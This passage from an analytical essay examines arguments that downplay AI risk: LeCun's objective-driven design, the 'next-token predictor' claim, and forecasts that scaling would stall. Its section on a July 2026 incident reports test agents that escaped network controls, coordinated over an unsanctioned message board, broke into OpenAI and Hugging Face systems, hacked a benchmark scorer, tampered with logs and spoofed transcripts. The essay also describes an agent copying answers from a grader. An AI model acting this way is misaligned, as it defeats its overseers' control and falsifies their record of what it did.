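LeCun's proposed safeguard depends on a particular design, which he calls objective-driven AI. As he explained it to Fridman, it works roughly like this:

1. The machine forms an abstract representation of the current situation.
2. It considers a sequence of actions and uses its world model to predict the result.
3. It calculates a cost, which is low if the result achieves the task and high if it breaks a rule, such as one against hurting people.
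4. It adjusts the actions to reduce the cost and repeats the process until it finds a plan good enough to carry out.

The total cost might be

C = C(task) + λ × C(rules)

where λ sets how much a broken rule counts. A language model has learned habits of good behaviour from examples, and LeCun thinks that a prompt unlike those examples can always break them. The objective-driven machine would check its rules every time it planned anything. He told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that such systems would be safe "by design", unlike language models, which developers try to make safe through fine-tuning.

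The design has this advantage, but it moves the difficulty into steps 2 and 3. If λ is too small, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a broken rule. Making the rules absolute removes that problem, but the machine must still recognise when an action would hurt somebody. LeCun pointed to both weaknesses himself while discussing reinforcement learning with Fridman, saying that a planning system can go wrong because its objective differs from what people want or because its world model makes false predictions. He also accepted that nobody would find a mathematical proof of safety, and that the rules would sometimes fail and need correcting.

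LeCun argues that engineers will correct AI's faults gradually. He compares AI to jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement, without any general theory of safe engines. He also expects better-behaved AIs to police any that go rogue. The jet engine comparison works if early AI failures, like engine failures, do limited enough harm that people can learn from them. People who fear catastrophe deny this, because a machine that can deceive its makers might hide its faults until it is too late to correct them. LeCun called the idea that a slight mistake would kill everyone "ridiculous". He was probably right about most mistakes, but the dispute is over whether any mistake could kill everyone.

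Nobody has built objective-driven AI on the scale LeCun has in mind, so his failed claims about language models do not count against it, and nobody has confirmed that it would be safe.

The two grounds affect each other, though. When Fridman asked about the danger, LeCun raised the objection that language models are not controllable, and said that the people who make it are "right". He could say so calmly because he did not expect language models to become powerful enough for it to matter. If they do become that powerful, his error formula would be a reason to worry, because his first ground would be wrong and his second would not apply, since he promised safety only for machines of a different design.

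Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a reader accepts LeCun's view and gives language models only a 5% chance of being the basis of the first AI as capable as people. She puts the chance of disaster at 20% if they are, because she thinks them hard to control, and at 0.1% if an objective-driven design gets there first. Her total is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

If the success of reasoning models persuades her to raise the 5% to 50%, the total rises to about 10% with nothing else changed. LeCun would reject the 20% figure, and his arguments about gradual progress and the lack of an urge to dominate support a lower one. But he has repeatedly said that the two designs are not equally safe, so his estimate of the risk should rise at least a little each time a language model does something he said it could not.

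He may have made that adjustment privately and found it too small to mention. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika discuss a future in which machines match people in every domain, and LeCun has "no question" that it will come. He compares scientists to the supervisors of brilliant students, and says that even if the machines are better researchers, "we will still be their boss". He says people build these tools to help themselves, which is a reason they would want to keep that role, but whether they could keep it depends on the safeguards.

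LeCun also judges other forecasters by their record. He told Fridman that for 12 or 15 years he had heard people claim that human-level AI was imminent, and that they had been "systematically wrong". By the same test, his own claims that use the word "never" should also carry less weight.

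## The claim that AI only predicts the next word

LeCun's doubts about language models concern what they can learn. Another common reassurance is that a language model only predicts the next word, so it has no goals and cannot pursue harmful ones. On this view, any harm would have to come from the people who use it.

Weather forecasting shows why this is plausible. A program can predict a hurricane without wanting one to come, and a model can predict a murderer's next line in a play without wanting anybody dead. The comparison fits pre-training because people wrote the training text before the model saw it, so the model's output can't change what the next word is. This stage can therefore favour a model that predicts well, but not one that makes things happen.

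### Who has made the claim

Two well-known statements from 2023 each contain part of the argument. Clegg stated the premise when he described Meta's models as guessing the next word. Taylor also quotes him contrasting these models with an imagined AI that "develops some autonomy and agency", so he did not rule out that a later system could have goals.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that any AI, present or future, might develop motives for killing people "a superstitious handwave". He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. This argument does not rely on next-word prediction. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks later, he said that a machine "has what we design into it".

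The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating a copy of Andreessen's essay, complained that its description of AI keeps changing. Andreessen gives AI human virtues when he promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" tutor, but when he discusses danger, he describes AI as only code that wants nothing. Andreessen could answer that a tutor need only behave compassionately, whether or not it feels compassion. By the same reasoning, a machine that behaves as if it had a harmful goal would be dangerous even if it wanted nothing.

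Among people with a stake in the industry, Sacks has since made the most similar claim, saying in August 2025 that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Andreessen's firm also repeated his case by reissuing his 2023 conversation with Casado on 5 January 2026, according to a podcast index.

People outside the industry use the next-word premise more freely. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper criticises a June 2025 Atlantic article by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models work "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses". Piper says that if such descriptions were true, they would justify dismissing both Silicon Valley's hype and warnings that AI might act against human interests.

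### What the two kinds of training reward

In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights, written θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

L(θ) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t in the training text, and p is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and falls steeply as it approaches zero.

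Even at this stage, the word "next" makes the model sound more short-sighted than it is. BorisTheBrave (2026) points out in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* that the model's computation on each token contributes to its predictions of many later ones. Training therefore favours computation that helps predict the rest of the passage as well as the next word.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer y to a prompt x, and a person or a program gives the answer a score R. Developers adjust the weights to raise the average score:

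J(θ) = Σ p(y | x; θ) × R(x, y)

The sum covers every possible answer, weighted by how likely the model is to give it.

Piper gave GPT-2, which has had only pre-training, the prompt "who was the president in 1880". It continued, "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". The history is invented, but the continuation is reasonable in form, because a phrase like the prompt often appears mid-sentence.

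Suppose that in the training text more prose follows 60% of such phrases, another quiz question follows 35%, and the right answer, Rutherford B. Hayes, follows only 5%. The table compares a model that matches these frequencies with one that usually answers the question. For simplicity, it treats each kind of continuation as a single choice.

| | Matches the text | Usually answers |
|---|---|---|
| More prose | 60% | 5% |
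| Another question | 35% | 5% |
| "Rutherford B. Hayes" | 5% | 90% |
| Average log-probability | −0.82 | −2.85 |
| Average reward, if only the right answer scores 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A model gets the highest possible pre-training score by exactly reproducing the frequencies in its training text, including the frequency of mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the highest reward goes to a model that always gives the best-scoring answer, however rare that answer was in the text.

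### From words to actions

An agent's text can be a command, unlike a chatbot's answer to a history question. Piper gives two examples from her own work. She asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find a model that had only had pre-training and run it on her laptop, and she had GPT-2 running within five minutes. Meanwhile, another copy was changing the code of a video game for her. When the game crashed, she told the agent only that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. It found the newest screenshot, read the message and fixed the fault.

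Developers can score an agent on the combined result of all its commands. Suppose they ask an agent to find out who was president in 1880 and save the answer in a file, and a program then checks only that file. Training will favour any series of commands that puts the right name there. The agent could look the answer up in an encyclopedia, or it could find the program's list of correct answers and copy from it. Both methods score 1, and training will strengthen whichever the agent happens to try more often.

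The model still produces one token at a time, so Clegg's description of its output applies. But the model is no longer comparable to a weather forecast, because this training rewards it for the effects of its output. In a behavioural sense, a system has a goal if it adjusts its actions to reach the same result when circumstances change. By this definition, a thermostat has the goal of keeping one room at one temperature, and an agent that tries a second approach when the first fails has the goal of completing whatever task it has.

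### Whether reward training is still prediction

Piper concludes that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are "not, in fact, simply next-token predictors". She points out that a chatbot asked for surprising, improbable text will write some, which would be odd if it could only produce the most likely continuation. A commenter on her article in The Argument replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The commenter added that later training shifts the predictions, but almost all the information comes from pre-training.

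The mathematics partly supports the commenter. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same log-probability objective as in pre-training. Reinforcement learning also resembles imitation, except that the model imitates its own successful attempts. In its simplest form, the model produces an answer, and the algorithm makes the same adjustment that pre-training would have made if that answer had been in the training text, multiplied by the reward.

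Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, and this makes it possible to calculate how much the predictions shift. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible probabilities are

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(R(y)/β)

With β at 1, the probability of the right answer about the president rises from 5% to only 12.5%, which fits the commenter's description of a shift. With β at 0.2, it rises to 89%. With β at 0.05, even an answer that began at one in a million would rise to 99.8%. This is still a reweighting of the old predictions, but with β that low, the old frequencies are of very little use in predicting what the model will do.

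The formula also has a limit that counts in the commenter's favour. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and the algorithm can reward only answers that the model produces. A one-in-a-million answer would appear about once in a million attempts. Training therefore depends heavily on what pre-training made likely, although success at easier steps can gradually make harder ones more likely.

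The commenter and Piper can both be right, one about where the information came from and the other about what determines the behaviour. DeepSeek's experiment showed both. Reward alone made a model far better at mathematics, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge without using it to get the answers right. But Piper goes too far when she credits almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to later training, because a model that had learned nothing from text would make no sensible attempts to reward.

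Scott Alexander takes a different approach in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, his reply in Astral Codex Ten to comments like this one. He argues that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people by favouring those who reproduced, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that the brain learns largely by predicting the next sensory input, a theory neuroscientists call predictive coding. People would then be "next-sense-datum predictors" in much the same way that models are next-token predictors, and nobody concludes from this that people don't really think.

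He also describes a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is a pure prediction task, since a line break is a token. The model tracked its position in the line using a spiral-shaped pattern in six dimensions, and compared that position with the line's length by a kind of rotation. The training objective required a good prediction but did not specify this method. Like the experiment on planned rhymes, this shows that a description of the training leaves out most of what happens inside the model.

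But Alexander's argument also makes it harder to infer harmful goals from the way a model was trained. He mentions monks who take vows of celibacy even though evolution shaped their brains for reproduction. Similarly, a model that developers trained with rewards might have goals other than reward, or no goals at all. Given this comparison with evolution, Andreessen could also object that people get their drives from a long struggle to survive, which no language model has been through. To find out whether training for task success produces anything equivalent, researchers have to look at how agents behave, not at the name of the training method.

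### Predicting a writer and being one

Many people also take "it only predicts text" to mean that AI's ability is limited, since a system trained to predict human writing seems unlikely to become cleverer than the writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has long held that this confuses predicting with imitating. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a physics professor, recorded online, who thinks silently about a student's question and then answers it. On this argument, a model must in effect do the kind of physics the professor did to predict a new answer accurately.

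Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down what happens to each patient. One doctor writes that a bat farmer has a cough and then develops a fever. The doctor only had to look at the thermometer to write "fever", but a model that reliably predicts that word across patients needs something like a theory of the disease.

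This shows that the training task can demand more than human intelligence, but a system may fall far short of mastering the task it is trained on. If a school graded its pupils on predicting lottery numbers, none of them would learn to do it. A model also has limited computation, and may improve its predictions more by getting slightly better at common sentences than by working out rare diseases. And even if a model understood chess better than any grandmaster, pre-training would still push it to predict the grandmaster's mistakes. Rewarding such a model for winning would be a way to bring out its hidden skill.

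On the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction alone might eventually lead to goals. A good predictor would have to focus on the important parts of a problem, and it could make its predictions more accurate by changing the world to fit them, as a scientist does by running an experiment. Focusing on part of a problem is quite different from wanting an outcome, though, and a model in ordinary pre-training cannot change text that somebody has already written. Yudkowsky and Soares call the question moot for current models, because developers also train them to complete tasks.

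### Goals as role-play

A more sophisticated reply is that agents do behave as if they had goals, but that this is role-play. Novels, forums and news reports are full of people who scheme, cheat and break into things. A model trained on these texts can continue a story about such a person, and a prompt that sets up a hacking exercise may lead it to act as a hacker in a story would. AGI Friday mentions a similar explanation from the AI safety researcher Rob Miles, who finds it unsurprising that models trained on the whole internet play characters who are conscious.

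The idea that a model is only playing a character is quite reassuring in a chat window, where a model playing a burglar only produces text. It is much less reassuring when the model runs in a loop with tools, because its output can then cause real actions. An actor playing a safecracker who opens a real safe causes the owner the same loss whether the actor wanted the money or was staying in character.

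The difference between a role and a trained goal still matters for predicting what an agent will do next. A role should depend on the prompt, so changing the prompt should end it, whereas a goal from training should show up in many settings. Developers could test this by giving a model the same task framed in several ways, and by comparing the model before and after its reward training. If only the reward-trained version broke the rules to raise its score, old stories about hackers would be a poor explanation for the behavior.

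### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks inside its own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The models were also running with reduced safeguards.

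Outsiders then examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox (a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else), used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds the investigators' counts of more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to join in.

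The investigators traced the agents' behaviour to the test they were taking, ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a general way to cheat on it within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs as part of that effort. noze reports that the investigators inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

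That differs slightly from earlier accounts. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to the test, and that OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Whether the agents were looking for the answers or trying to understand the scorer, nobody who investigated described an attack for its own sake.

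OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" rather than dismissing the episode as a model continuing text. The news site CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that the company had concluded that alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. The behaviour had first appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in.

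Others resisted the language of rogue AI. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode quotes Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, as saying that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Buckley said people gave them an objective in an environment designed to reward successful break-ins, and they pursued it too far. Bode also quotes an analysis that found the agents clumsy because they repeated completed steps and produced reams of incoherent text. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, however, quotes someone calling the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing task success in unintended ways. That description and Buckley's agree about most of what happened, since both say the agents were pursuing an objective. Buckley was denying that they had invented it.

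The evidence about motive has weaknesses. Six days is a short time to read the output of 1,200 agents, and the investigators depended on OpenAI for access. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an agent's written record was not always a true account of what it did. Role-play may also explain part of the behaviour, because the test asked the agents to hack. It explains less well why so many of them worked for days on the scorer, which the test had not asked them to attack. A history of reward for high scores would explain that directly, but confirming this would require comparing the prototype with earlier versions.

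This was also a single episode with an unreleased model under unusual conditions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's statement that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate. Reduced safeguards make a model more likely to do something it would otherwise refuse, but they don't explain how a system that can't pursue an objective could have pursued one for a week.

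### Which versions survive

People use the phrase "it only predicts the next word" to support several different claims, and the incident affects them differently.

| Claim | After July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model produces one token at a time | Still true |
| It can't pursue an objective through many steps | False |
| It does only what its developers intend | False |
| It pursues only objectives that people gave it | Survives, if intermediate aims don't count |
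| It has no malice and no wish to live | Survives |
| It can't do serious damage unless somebody wants it to | Much weaker |

The claim that people supply an AI's objectives still holds in a limited sense, but it offers little reassurance. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill and used a test score to do so. The agents then adopted aims that nobody had given them, such as getting out onto the internet, because these helped with the score. Like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, they worked against the controls around them because the task was easier without those controls, which required no instinct for survival.

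None of this shows that an agent is likely to kill anyone. The break-in was a crime against computer systems, and the people running those systems stopped it. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That is a forecast about more capable systems, and it needs other evidence, such as evidence on whether developers can detect such behaviour early. But the incident removes one reason for thinking such evidence unnecessary, which was the assumption that an AI with no drives of its own does no harm unless somebody intends it.

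Clegg was talking about Llama 2 in 2023, so the conduct of another company's agents three years later can't show that he was wrong. Sacks's "zero" is also largely correct if he meant that people still supply the main objective, and he had said that the situation could change.

Andreessen's claim was broader, and the incident bears on two of his arguments. The first is that AI has only what people design into it. OpenAI's engineers designed the test, the scorer and the barriers, but not the message board or the attack, which resulted from training and the situation. The argument still holds if "design" includes every unforeseen result of training, but then it is no longer reassuring.

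In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen also argued against a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine turns the whole world into paperclips. He said such a machine would have to be clever enough to evade every control, yet so stupid that it cared about nothing but paperclips, and that anyone could already have a good moral discussion with a chatbot. The interviewer asked whether Andreessen wasn't making a similar separation himself, between enormous intelligence and a complete lack of will. The agents in July were far from superintelligent, but they were skilled at evading controls and preoccupied with one test. The agent that declined to join in is some evidence for Andreessen's view, since its moral judgment affected what it did, but about 700 others took part.

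In his essay, Andreessen had called the fear of AI unscientific because its proponents offered no testable hypothesis. When the interviewer asked what finding would change his own mind, he replied by asking whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". The reply was half a joke, and it would be unfair to hold him to the wording, but he gave no serious answer to the question he had put to critics. The agents that broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems came uncomfortably close to seizing control of computers, though not to the rest of his test.

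Andreessen has revised his view of what AI can do. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the latest models were "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026). Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that in the same interview he imagined programmers overseeing thousands of bots. Both remarks came before the break-in, so they can't show whether it changed his mind about goals. But a workforce of bots is useful only if each one can pursue an objective without constant supervision, and that same ability is why it matters if a bot pursues its objective in a way its owner would have forbidden.

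## Predictions that scaling would stop working

Clegg and Andreessen were describing what kind of thing a language model is. Other technical claims concern how far such models can go. Since 2022 critics, journalists and some of the people who built the models have announced that progress was slowing or soon would, and some listeners have concluded that the danger was receding too. Such announcements can mean three different things:

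1. Larger pre-training runs give smaller gains.
2. AI as a whole will improve more slowly.
3. Advanced AI is too far off to be dangerous.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because developers may find other ways to improve a model. Nor does the second imply the third, since a slower approach to a dangerous system may still leave too little time to prepare for it. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduces two researchers who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gives such an explosion before 2029 a more than 50% chance. Both think that civilisation needs a plan, and that the difference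 between their probabilities isn't large enough to change that.

### Why returns diminish even when scaling works

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's models improved along smooth curves as the company added computation, data and size. For computation C, the curve was roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Using ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Starting from a loss of 1, four tenfold increases reduce it to 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.63. The fourth increase reduces the loss by less than the first and takes a thousand times as much additional computation.

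Someone who says that larger runs bring diminishing returns is describing what the scaling law predicted from the start. Scaling would hit a wall only if the loss stopped following that law's curve or if a lower loss stopped making models more useful. The second is harder to check, because a small fall in the loss might come from better guesses at common phrases or from a new ability to follow a proof.

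### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus made the best-known prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). The title is blunter than the essay, in which he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He objected that Kaplan's curves measured how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as comprehension. He also compared them to Moore's law, a trend in chip-making that held for decades and then arguably slowed, and cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

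One of his examples came from tests he had run with the computer scientist Ernie Davis. They gave GPT-3 a story about someone with a bad cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

Marcus did not find this reassuring, and argued that people should be much more careful with deep learning wherever a single error can kill, as in radiology or driverless cars. He also described a team that had considered using GPT-3 as a counsellor for suicidal people, until it generated a reply telling a tester that he should kill himself.

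The prediction did badly. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with far more computation than GPT-3. It reasoned much better and made fewer factual errors. Any current chatbot can also explain that grape juice is harmless. Post-training accounted for some of GPT-4's improvement, but much of it came from the kind of scaling that Marcus had thought might be running out.

In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the breadth of human intelligence. That claim has held up so far, at least on demanding definitions of AGI. But he had also suggested, wrongly, that scaling might already have reached its limits.

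He did better with the predictions about GPT-4 that he published on Christmas Day 2022, before its release. He expected it to make stupid errors that nobody could anticipate, invent facts fluently, and have safeguards that were too weak for some requests and too strict for others. All three predictions came true. In November 2025, he reprinted the list in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (Marcus, 2025) and argued that hundreds of later models had shown "always the same failure modes". He also wrote there that he and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought scaling was "largely played out", a claim that was severely tested over the following year.

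### The plateau of late 2024

By then, Marcus was no longer alone. Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported for Reuters that the leading laboratories had met delays and disappointing results in trying to outdo GPT-4. A training run could cost tens of millions of dollars, hardware was likely to fail, and researchers might wait months to find out how good the model was. Developers had also used up the easily available text. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, a commentary written the next day, called his statement a big deal because he was perhaps the most influential champion of scaling.

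Industry leaders publicly disputed these predictions. According to Windows Central (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There's no wall." Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, saw no evidence that the scaling laws had begun to stop, though he expected them to stop eventually. Developers usually have a financial interest in denying a slowdown, since investors are paying for the next model. This incentive fits poorly with the expectation that companies always play down what their technology can do.

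Even people within the industry described the same months very differently. In October 2024 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit". MediaPost's *Google, OpenAI Chiefs Tout AI Innovations Next Year, Albeit More Difficult* (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in December that the low-hanging fruit was gone and the hill was steeper. Weil seems to have meant the new methods behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Pichai was speaking about progress in general, but he also correctly predicted a lot of it in 2025, with models reasoning better and completing a series of steps more reliably.

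Sutskever made only the first of the three claims. Dastin (2024), *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reports that he told a conference that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He still predicted superintelligence. He also expected systems that reason to be harder to predict, and gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after a move that baffled experts.

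OpenAI's results soon showed how the first claim could be true even if the second was false. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and published scores on the qualifying exam for an American mathematics olympiad. Its earlier model GPT-4o scored 9.3%, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, and o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Making the model larger raised the score, but reinforcement learning and more time to work on each problem raised it much more.

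The sceptics deserve credit for saying that bigger pre-training runs would not be enough, and developers began to look for other ways to improve their models. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told an audience in October 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That sort of calculation is unusually useful in poker, so the same ratio won't hold for every task, but the result explains why the companies changed direction.

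Developers faced little criticism for their own predictions about scaling. Hu and Tong note that since ChatGPT's release, technology companies had publicly maintained that more data and computing power would consistently improve their models. When larger training runs gave disappointing results, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced "a second scaling law", for computation at the time of use. The new method worked, and the companies could say that scaling had never stopped. Marcus could fairly reply that they had kept the word "scaling" but changed what it referred to, much as he had done with his essay.

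### GPT-5 and the claim that doom was refuted

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Transformer wrote that the popular story was now that a slowdown was inevitable, and worried that policymakers would see less need to prepare for powerful AI. It blamed the name for much of this reaction. If OpenAI had called its earlier reasoning model, o3, GPT-5, the improvement over GPT-4 would have looked enormous. The company had also signalled that bigger models were coming, so GPT-5 was a poor test of what the largest training runs could do.

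Sacks posted his statement two days after the release, and Transformer treats it as part of the same reaction, but he didn't predict a slowdown. He praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies and based his argument on competition, adding that their models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics while none became all-knowing.

Most of this fairly described August 2025. Its weak point is that Sacks wrote, in the past tense, that the doom narratives "were wrong" when many of the forecasts he had in mind had years left to run. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", which comes close to the third claim.

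*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) contrasted this view with that of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thought AI might learn to improve itself and so advance faster. Albergotti pointed out that models still made very basic mistakes, and expected them to need human supervision for most tasks for the foreseeable future. The two forecasts are compatible, because a system can improve quickly at hard tasks while remaining unreliable at easy ones.

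### What the measurements show

Four measures cover most of the period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they must work out.

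| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | 126 | 150 (GPT-5) | 167 (September) |
| METR 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5) | About 12 hours (February) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | Did not exist | About 5% | 98% (September) |
| ARC-AGI-3, best score | Did not exist | Did not exist | 0.5% (March), 63% (September) |

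None of these shows a slowdown after GPT-5. Epoch's index rose about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch dates the change of pace to around April 2024, a few months before the first reports of a plateau. The index's scale is arbitrary, though, so combining the tests differently could make the same progress look steadier.

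METR warns against reading too much into its own numbers. To get a horizon, it fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. Such a model would therefore be far from able to replace someone who works a 12-hour shift.

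The tasks also come mostly from software and related technical work, and METR is running out of long ones. In spring 2026 it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. In March it had fixed a fault in its method, and the fix lowered recent values by up to 20%, including the figure for GPT-5 in the table. That correction is small compared with the growth in the horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was about sixtyfold.

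The 5% and 98% mathematics scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Tier 4 can't measure much further progress now that a model has answered nearly all of its problems.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI #196*, treated the hypothesis as proved and reported that Anthropic had cut the version written in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

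The ARC-AGI-3 result bears most directly on Marcus's essay, because the benchmark tests much the same weakness that he saw in neural networks. In 2022 he had emphasised a contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, so that players can't succeed by memorising it. A program that followed explicit symbolic rules had beaten the best neural networks by three to one. Marcus took this as evidence that neural networks do badly when they meet something new, and that developers would have to combine them with symbolic methods, which use explicit codes for things and rules for manipulating those codes.

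*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the ARC Prize Foundation's announcement that Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test). The 63% score is the one to compare with other models' scores. Marcus called the system "pretty impressive" and found the result extraordinarily vindicating because Astra had kept compact notes on each environment's layout and controls. He counts these notes as a symbolic model of the world.

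Marcus may be right that symbols were necessary, but he had presented them as something that scaled-up neural networks lacked and developers would have to supply. If Astra learned to write such notes during training, the result counts against that part of his argument. Marcus conceded that outsiders don't know how the system works, so he can't yet claim vindication with much confidence.

Sceptics have a better case on usefulness outside tests. Marcus suspects that Astra performs best where software can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and will have many problems with open-ended work. His suspicion fits how developers train reasoning models, and all four measures lean towards tasks with checkable answers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive than they seem because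 they lack basic abilities to learn. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

The first claim remains hard to judge because developers rarely publish the results of their pre-training runs. In November 2026, according to thezvi, OpenAI shared how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and called on others to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. If other companies follow, outsiders will be able to see whether larger runs still lower perplexity as much as the curves predict, provided they also know how much computation each run used and which text the company measured perplexity on.

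### Who turned a slowdown into a reassurance

Most people who predicted limits to scaling did not use that prediction to play down the danger. LeCun is the main exception among developers. He argued for reassurance partly because he thought language models were a dead end.

| Speaker | Role | Prediction | Conclusion about risk | Outcome | Later statement on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Outside critic | March 2022: scaling limits may already be near | Don't rely on deep learning where errors can kill | Wrong about the timing | Early 2026: society should work much harder on AI safety |
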